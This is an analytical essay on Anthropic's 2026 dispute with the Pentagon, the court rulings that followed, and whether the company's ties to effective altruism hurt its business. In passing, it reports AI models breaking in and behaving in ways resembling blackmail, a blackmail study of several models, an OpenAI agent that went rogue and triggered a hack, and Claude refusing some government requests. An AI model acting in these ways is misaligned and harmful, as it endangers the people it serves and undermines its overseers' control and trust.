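Anthropic's prospectus listed its models' break-ins and behaviour "resembling blackmail" among the risks to the business, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху* (roughly, "Anthropic stokes fear"). Investors still bought a record amount of shares. This shows that the warnings didn't put them off, but not that they liked the warnings, since a company with Anthropic's growth could probably have sold its shares with a much less alarming list of risks.

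Frightening claims also attract regulation, because officials who are persuaded that a product resembles a weapon are likely to regulate it like one. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* points out that the Trump administration had tried to restrict access to models with strong hacking skills on national security grounds even before the Hugging Face breach. In June 2026, the administration's export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

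### Publishing against oneself

Anthropic's defenders often say that it must be sincere, because no company would publish such things about its own product without good reason. Economists would ask whether publication is a costly signal, an action that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere company wouldn't find it worthwhile.

Suppose a report costs the company $100 million in lost orders. If the publicity brings in $150 million, a cynical company will publish just as readily as a sincere one, so publication is not evidence of sincerity. If the publicity brings in only $20 million, a cynical company will keep quiet, so publication is good evidence of sincerity.

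The blackmail study is a moderately good signal. It made Claude look bad without making it look useful, but it also showed several rivals doing nearly as badly, which reduced the harm to Anthropic. Withholding Mythos hurt the company more but also brought it more publicity. Mowshowitz agrees that many of the decisions Amodei lists hurt Anthropic substantially, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

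The most convincing evidence against the charge of fear marketing is in the duller parts of the August risk report. Anthropic admitted that a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months, that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had left agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. Mowshowitz discusses these admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and thinks the company could have kept some of them to itself. They make Anthropic sound careless without making Claude sound powerful, and a company with its reputation would have strong reasons not to advertise carelessness.

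People who write such documents at other companies also seem to believe what they write. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest in autumn 2026, as Mowshowitz describes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson isn't even very worried about extinction, but he left because he thought the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. It would be strange to give up that job over dangers he had invented for publicity.

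A cynic can still reply that candour is profitable in the long run. Business customers like a supplier they can trust, and Anthropic may have worked out that admitting small faults makes people believe it about large ones. This could be part of the motive. But the strategy fails as soon as someone catches the company making things up, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its reports accurate.

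## Effective altruism in the Trump administration's conflict with Anthropic

Officials in the Trump administration complained about Anthropic for months before they punished it, and many of their early complaints were about party politics. In 2025 the administration promised to make AI companies with federal contracts align their models with its views on climate change, transgender identity and diversity programmes, as Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) recounts. Officials called this "ideological neutrality". The rule covered all of these contractors, but in October, the same month as his post about regulatory capture, David Sacks accused Anthropic in particular of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states.

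Some of the hostility was personal. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats, Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and the president, officials advised against it, and one explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

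The government still bought more of Anthropic's products in 2025. In June, Claude passed the highest level of federal cloud security checks for unclassified work. The Pentagon signed its $200 million agreement with the company in July, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought over the dispute. The terms for Claude Gov, the version for national security work, let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons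 attack without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

From December to early March, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, Hegseth's under secretary. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can lawfully buy location records from data brokers, and an AI system could combine them with other records to build a profile of almost anyone.

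On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. In his memo he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", but the order applied to every supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier could endanger defence systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience"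 agree.

### The order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by people with no idea of the real world, but did not mention effective altruism.

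In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic had tried to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and mocked its "defective altruism". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

Michael wrote the justification afterwards, in a four-page memo on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael argued that Anthropic had become a hostile party that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, saying "we are very close here".

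### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin, a Biden appointee, blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. She made her decision final on 27 August.

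Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Officials first raised the idea after the negotiations became public, and they acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth's insulting remark about effective altruism helped Anthropic win, because Lin quoted it as evidence that he was punishing the company for its rhetoric.

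Lin also found Michael's main fear unfounded. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The government stopped claiming otherwise and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

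The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the government on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and was joined by Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees.

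| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term |
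| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the designation |

According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas reasoned that a company "manipulates" a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He saw no sign of retaliation, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy on AI safety and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits.

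The courts gave different reasons for the conflict, but they were judging different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the federal housing regulator had to stop using it too, or why a company that makes boots for the army couldn't use it for payroll. Retaliation explains those measures much better. Calvert (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the government's security allegations flimsy in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*.

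### Who should set the terms of military use?

The administration has a better argument than its insults suggest. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the argument that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The institute, which is close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

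If Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid autonomous weapons, a commander who relies on it to help stop incoming missiles needs to know before an attack whether it will work. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas worried a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The military can plan around a law passed by Congress more easily than around a company's interpretation of its own contract.

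Some evidence supported the worry. Michael told Lin's court that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If this is accurate, it was a bad proposal for responding to a missile attack. An Anthropic executive had also alarmed the department by asking a contractor about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

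The simplest reply is that the government could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. A company doesn't take control of the military by declining to sell it a service. If the company's limits make a product unsuitable, the customer can end the contract. The argument about elected government supports ending the contract, but not forbidding contractors from using Claude in their unrelated work.

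Anthropic's limits were also partly a judgement about its product, much as an aircraft manufacturer can state a maximum load without telling the air force which wars to fight. The comparison fits autonomous weapons fairly well, since Amodei objected that Claude wasn't reliable enough yet, but it fits surveillance less well, since he was partly concerned that Claude might be too effective.

On surveillance, Anthropic could answer that "all lawful uses" gives the executive branch wide discretion, because it interprets many of the relevant laws itself, often in secret. Someone who cares about democratic control should want Congress to write the rules. Congress hasn't done so, which leaves the decision to either a cabinet secretary or a supplier. The secretary has the better democratic claim to make it, but the supplier is still entitled to refuse.

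Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge in the D.C. Circuit, warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being "designated a national security threat". According to the National Law Review's commentary, even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a supply chain risk, because it can deny the government access.

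### Mythos and the temporary ban

The government kept working with Anthropic while fighting it in court. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed cooperating on Claude Mythos. Lin cited news reports from that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

In June, the Commerce Department issued a temporary export order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Trump may have been referring to this order in September, when he wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) quotes the post and mentions the Pentagon's designation and a temporary ban on one advanced model.

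### The campaign of September 2026

Amodei's essay on pacing AI development came out on 12 September, about two weeks after Lin's ruling. Sacks replied the next day, telling him and Sam Altman to "go ahead". He said he would support them if their unreleased models really were that frightening, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also told them to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, since they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)).

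Sacks was right that a company can slow down without asking anyone. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and may not make the world much safer, which is why Amodei wanted agreements. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also need the government's help to avoid breaking antitrust law. Sacks's point about lawsuits is plausible, but it weakens the theory that ideology is behind the warnings, because an executive who fears being sued has a reason to slow down whether or not he believes in effective altruism.

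On 14 September Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That day he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. Basu (2026) noted in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put these fears in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and blamed Democrats for stoking them. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", which is closer to a charge of regulatory capture than to a complaint about philosophy.

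The Defense Department was the part of the government that attacked effective altruism by name. It posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner reported. Gold wrote in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Semafor, 2026) that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The post reproduced with that article came from the account of the department's chief technology officer, a title Michael also holds. At least part of the campaign therefore came from the office that had negotiated with Anthropic and just lost to it in court.

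A Trump political adviser outside the White House then wrote a memo about effective altruism, which circulated inside the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo obtained it. The adviser accused effective altruists of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named both Amodeis among the people who had built the movement's network. A section on their family and professional ties was titled "The Anthropic knot".

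The memo exaggerates Dario Amodei's role in effective altruism. He was an early supporter, but other people founded the movement's main organisations. The adviser did identify a real disagreement. Singer gives a foreigner's life the same weight as an American's, and a president who promises to put America first can't accept that. But giving them equal weight doesn't put foreigners above citizens. One source close to the administration called Amodei's approach "globalist", which is a strange description because he wants stricter limits than Trump does on selling chips to China.

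Critics told Forlini that the attack on effective altruism was a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI. The timing fits that view, since the midterm elections were seven weeks away and many voters opposed new data centres. An obscure movement that studies subjects such as shrimp welfare is also easier to attack than a worried majority of the public. But some people outside Trump's base dislike the movement too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

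### Did effective altruism cause the conflict?

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism changed little while its relations with the government alternated between cooperation and conflict. When the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was still one of the company's trustees. He left in January 2026, a month before Hegseth complained about the company's altruism. In April, the White House was discussing Mythos with Anthropic's chief executive, just after expelling the company from government work. If the ties themselves had been intolerable, the Pentagon would have had more reason to object in 2025.

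The contract dispute explains the break much better than effective altruism does. Anthropic could have met Hegseth's ultimatum by signing, without anyone renouncing a philosophy. Michael thought a deal was close even after the designation.

The best evidence that ideology helped cause the conflict comes from the government's court filings. Its lawyers argued that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". On that view, officials distrusted the company because of its values, and even a signed contract would not have reassured them. But Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had doubted Anthropic's trustworthiness before the dispute became public, so the distrust looks more like a result of the dispute than its cause.

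In a memo to staff on 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei blamed the conflict on Anthropic's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up the two limits. Amodei was not neutral, but Trump's post that day supports the political part of his explanation, since almost all its insults were partisan. Officials already had those political grievances in 2025, when the government was still signing contracts with Anthropic, so the grievances probably explain how harshly it treated the company in 2026 better than they explain why the dispute began.

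Competition also meant the government had less to lose by punishing Anthropic. Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. There is no evidence that OpenAI or any other rival asked for the designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

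The most useful comparison is with OpenAI, whose deal with the Pentagon included the same two principles, according to Altman, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater". If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it punished Anthropic for requesting, and something besides the limits must explain why it treated the companies differently. The contract terms explain most of the difference if Amodei was right that OpenAI had conceded the substance of those limits.

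In September Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Sacks criticised them both, but in the posts AP reported, Trump singled out Anthropic by name. OpenAI had once taken money from Open Philanthropy, but that didn't make it a target of the campaign. Officials' hostility therefore seems to depend less on an executive's beliefs about AI than on whether his company has fought with the Pentagon and whether officials see it as Democratic. Comparing the two companies can't settle the matter, though, because they differ in many ways, and Anthropic's current ties to the movement are much closer than OpenAI's.

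Effective altruism could still have caused the conflict indirectly, by making Anthropic insist on its limits. The company told Lin's court that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values". People who founded a company because they feared AI are probably more willing than most to refuse a large customer. But people can oppose mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without being effective altruists. The groups that backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians.

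The dispute began over contract terms, and Anthropic's public refusal and its reputation as a Democratic company probably made the punishment much worse. Hegseth and Michael used "effective altruism" as a label for what they disliked about the company. The label had some basis in Anthropic's history, but the Pentagon had been content to work with the same people until they refused to sign.

### The White House accord and relations since

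Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made with Trump, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. In early December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

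Two weeks before the accord, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a good president. Outside auditors are much closer to what Amodei had asked for in his essay, though how close will depend on what they can see and whether anyone enforces their findings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. He later welcomed a founder's planned gift to Trump Accounts.

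The lawsuits still continued, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, as did the Catholic theologians, who argued that Anthropic's position conforms with Church teaching (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

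In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider bans, and the government had taken no further action in that case by October, when the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reviewed the two rulings. But the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, so the defence contractors it covers must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

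## Whether the association cost Anthropic business or influence

We can't observe how Anthropic would have done if nobody had connected it with effective altruism, so any estimate of the sales or influence it may have lost because of the association involves some guesswork.

The question is whether the same people, selling the same models, would have found more customers or persuaded more officials if nobody had associated them with effective altruism. Imagining Anthropic without any ties to the movement would be a broader comparison, because the company would have lacked Jaan Tallinn's money, FTX's $500 million and some of its early researchers, and might never have got started.

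It is also easy to blame effective altruism for the effects of something else. People who avoid Anthropic, or choose it, may be reacting to:

- the label, meaning the belief that Anthropic is an effective altruist company
- the safety stance, meaning its warnings about AI and its requests for regulation
- the quarrel, meaning its refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the government's punishment

A defense contractor that drops Claude to protect its Pentagon work is reacting to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its managers may never have heard of effective altruism.

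An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could show several thousand corporate buyers a description of Anthropic and its products, with a paragraph about effective altruism, the safety warnings or the Pentagon added for a randomly chosen group, and ask everyone how likely they were to buy. Anthropic could also learn from its records of why customers turn it down and what share of job candidates accept its offers. Nobody has published such data. The next best evidence is timing, because effective altruism's reputation suffered most after FTX collapsed in November 2022 and again when the administration attacked the movement in September 2026, while the Pentagon dispute became public in February 2026.

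### Sales and customers

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. Mint reported that it was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which according to thezvi was 45% higher than in the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compared with previous quarter | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | | Designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March |
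| Second | about $11.6 billion | about 2.5 times | Restricted exports of two models in June |
| Third | $16.8 billion | 1.45 times | Attacked effective altruism from mid-September |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which suggests that the Pentagon's designation did not drive away a large share of its customers. Most of the third-quarter slowdown had happened by the time the campaign against effective altruism began, about two weeks before the quarter ended. Zvi Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on the models, saying that customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The June export order may also have contributed, but any resulting loss would be due to government action, not the effective altruism label.

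Growth this fast can hide a large loss of sales. If Anthropic's reputation cost it 20% of its potential sales in the first half of 2026, it would otherwise have taken in about $20.4 billion, and its revenue would have grown 17-fold in a year instead of nearly 14-fold. Either rate would look like a success, so the revenue figures can rule out a disaster but not a loss of several billion dollars in sales.

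Market share is a better measure because it excludes the growth of the whole market. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that the company's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The association didn't keep businesses away in those years, even though FTX had just collapsed and effective altruism's reputation was at its worst. The estimates stop before the Pentagon dispute, but Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026.

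The obvious explanation for the gains is that businesses liked the product. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Users also seem satisfied. Sostav's *Пользователи больше всего довольны Claude* reported that Claude came first in a YouGov ranking of satisfaction with AI services, with 59.3 points to ChatGPT's 53.5, although ChatGPT remained the brand Americans preferred overall. A company with a better product can gain customers whether its reputation helps or hurts, so its sales are weak evidence of the reputation's effect.

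### What the quarrel cost

The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth up to $200 million. That maximum equals 4.3% of its 2025 revenue and 0.6% of the $35 billion it took in during the twelve months to September 2026. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic takes in that much in about 26 hours. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, all its government contracts together bring in less than 1% of annual revenue.

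The percentages leave out the defence business that Anthropic might have won later. Until the break, it had been a leading supplier of AI for classified work. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced in June that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Even if Anthropic wins in court and returns, it will have to share that market with other suppliers.

Anthropic has claimed losses much larger than the contract. In March its executives told Judge Lin's court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. They said one partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model, ending expected business worth more than $100 million. Anthropic was asking for an injunction, so it had to show that it was being harmed. Some customers surely left or hesitated. But a loss of $3 billion would have been about 8% of what Anthropic would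 otherwise have earned in the first nine months of the year, too little to notice amid so much growth.

The quarrel also brought in users. On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude became the top free app in Apple's store, according to the news site Briefly. Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, found that American downloads of Claude rose 51% that day. OpenAI had just announced its own Pentagon deal, and the number of people deleting ChatGPT roughly quadrupled. Claude had been climbing the charts since a Super Bowl advertisement three weeks earlier, but that doesn't explain why people suddenly deleted ChatGPT. Most people who download a free app never pay for it, so the publicity may have been worth much less than the lost business contracts.

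### The prospectus and the share price

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said it still expected to continue its political advocacy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) lists actions Anthropic thought officials might take, including investigations, worse treatment in procurement and security clearances, and immigration measures against its staff. Anthropic described no case in which an employee had lost a visa.

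In the passages that reporters quoted, Anthropic attributed the hostility to its public positions, policy advocacy, "stated values" and executives' statements. Most of these concern its stance on AI safety. "Stated values" is the closest reference to effective altruism, but the phrase covers much else. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings show what Anthropic's lawyers thought possible. They don't estimate how much any of it would cost the company.

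The share price is even weaker evidence of whether the association hurt Anthropic. It fell by a third and then rose by more than half within two weeks, and swings like that don't reflect a careful assessment of the company's moral philosophy. According to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026), after opening at $111.50, the shares touched $75.61 on 24 November and closed that day at $81.91. By 3 December they were back above $120.

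Analysts gave ordinary reasons for the fall in Anthropic's share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* cited a wider sell-off in technology shares, worries about the cost of data centres, and competition from cheaper open-weight models. One fund manager thought the shares had been overpriced. The shares also missed a rally that followed Nvidia's decision on 23 November to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reported that three brokerages remained positive about the company.

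The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or about 40 times the past year's sales. That price makes it hard to argue that investors had been scared off, but they might have paid 45 times sales if the company had been on better terms with the president. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that the military ban might repel some investors and attract others. The September campaign came before the listing, so its effect can't be measured by comparing share prices before and after.

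### Hiring and keeping staff

Anthropic's reputation has probably helped it hire, especially early on, when few people worked on AI safety and many of them were effective altruists. A company those people trusted had an advantage, and the label itself may have helped because candidates knew what it meant and many of them liked it.

Anthropic's retention figures are good but hard to interpret. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had a two-year retention rate of 80%, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. That summer, when Meta was offering some researchers enormous pay packages, Dario Amodei told Alex Kantrowitz that Meta had hired away far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies,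 though as Anthropic's chief executive he had an incentive to say so.

DeepMind kept its researchers almost as well as Anthropic did, and it has the weakest ties to effective altruism of the three frontier labs. So a lab doesn't need the movement to keep its researchers. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, which gave people a reason to stay whatever they thought of the mission. The SignalFire figures are consistent with the safety stance helping retention, but they provide little evidence that the association with effective altruism helps.

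A company known for safety can also lose staff who come to think it isn't living up to that reputation. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and resigned within the year. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Millions of people read his resignation. A company that had promised less might not have hired him, and his resignation from it wouldn't have drawn that many readers.

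Anthropic's advantage in recruiting effective altruists must matter less now, because the company grew from 160 employees in the summer of 2023 to about 5,300 in September 2026, far more than the movement could supply. Most of its recent recruits probably compared employers on pay, colleagues and the quality of the models, as engineers do elsewhere.

### What the public knows

Most Americans don't know what effective altruism is, so they can't hold it against Anthropic. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults. Although 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really had.

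Anthropic itself was much better known, though less so than OpenAI. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic and 74% had heard of OpenAI in March 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon's designation. The survey also included an invented company, Moros, which 1.8% of voters said they had heard of, about the same share of the public as was familiar with effective altruism in 2025.

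More people must know of effective altruism since the administration's campaign. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026), an AFP report from November, describes how the New York Post attacked the once little-known movement as a "wacky cult". Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism saw the attention as an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now". But no pollster has published a survey on whether Americans know that Anthropic is linked to effective altruism, or whether they would mind.

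Polls on the Pentagon dispute show a large party divide, but it depends heavily on the question asked. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked voters in March whether they sided with Anthropic or with Pete Hegseth. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) published a late-February poll that asked about the principle and about penalising the company.

| Answer favourable to Anthropic | All | Democrats | Republicans |
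|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 47% | 78% | 14% |
| AI companies may restrict how others use their technology (ITIF) | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Penalising Anthropic is overreach, among those aware of the dispute (ITIF) | 50% | 57% | 39% |

Three times as many Republicans supported a company's right to set limits as supported Anthropic against Hegseth. The two polls used different samples and wording, so the exact size of the gap isn't reliable. But the gap suggests that Republicans objected less to Anthropic's position than to its fight with a member of Trump's cabinet. Neither question mentioned effective altruism in the wording the pollsters reported.

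The partisan divide nearly disappears when people rate the company in general. Anthropic came 15th in the Harris Poll's May 2026 ranking of the 100 most visible American brands, and Republicans' and Democrats' scores for it differed by one point, according to Axios (2026). OpenAI came 68th, and Republicans scored it 12 points higher than Democrats did. If the label or the quarrel had done lasting damage to Republicans' views of Anthropic, the gap should have been far wider two months after the designation.

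Another poll that month was much less favorable. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reported that voters viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively by margins of 20 to 42 points. Dario Amodei's net rating was -33 points and Sam Altman's was -51. A company can rank well against other brands and still be unpopular with voters who distrust AI, so the two polls don't directly contradict each other. Both rated Anthropic or its chief executive above the OpenAI counterpart.

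Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of 18- to 34-year-olds told CNBC they didn't trust Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly, and that they gave much the same answer about six other technology chiefs. Palantir's Alex Karp and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg are not known as effective altruists, so the distrust must come mainly from something other than effective altruism.

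Polls that break down opinion of Anthropic by party also reflect each party's views on AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 46% in 2023, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. A company that warns about AI would have ended up closer to the Democrats over those years even if its founders had no ties to effective altruism.

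### Influence in Washington and the states

Anthropic's influence depends more on a few hundred people in government than on the entire public, and those people have heard of effective altruism. If the label has hurt Anthropic, it has most likely done so among them.

Even with the Trump administration, other grievances came first. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration* relays the Wall Street Journal's report that David Sacks had taken the company's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that it wouldn't support his agenda. Amodei had also called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. Either the hiring or the remark would have made trouble for a company with no ties to effective altruism. Amodei was missing from a dinner that Trump gave for technology executives in September 2025, but that proves little, since Huang and Elon Musk weren't there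 either.

A year later Trump mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel", but the two had dinner together that autumn. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies covers the whole industry, so it isn't evidence that officials singled out Anthropic.

Anthropic has done fairly well on policy despite having many enemies in the White House. California and New York passed transparency laws it supported or welcomed, and the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that it opposed. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, as Anthropic had long wanted. However, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Anthropic had given qualified support, and Congress has not passed any of its federal proposals. Lawmakers and officials had many reasons of their own for these decisions, so they are weak evidence of Anthropic's influence and of how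 the effective altruism label affected it.

Anthropic also gained allies in 2026, including winning candidates backed by Public First and the varied groups that supported the company in court. The candidates' support is partly explained by money, while the groups filed briefs because of Anthropic's two limits on military use. The company's work on state laws also helped provoke opposition from Leading the Future, a well-funded group, though the group was responding to Anthropic's safety stance.

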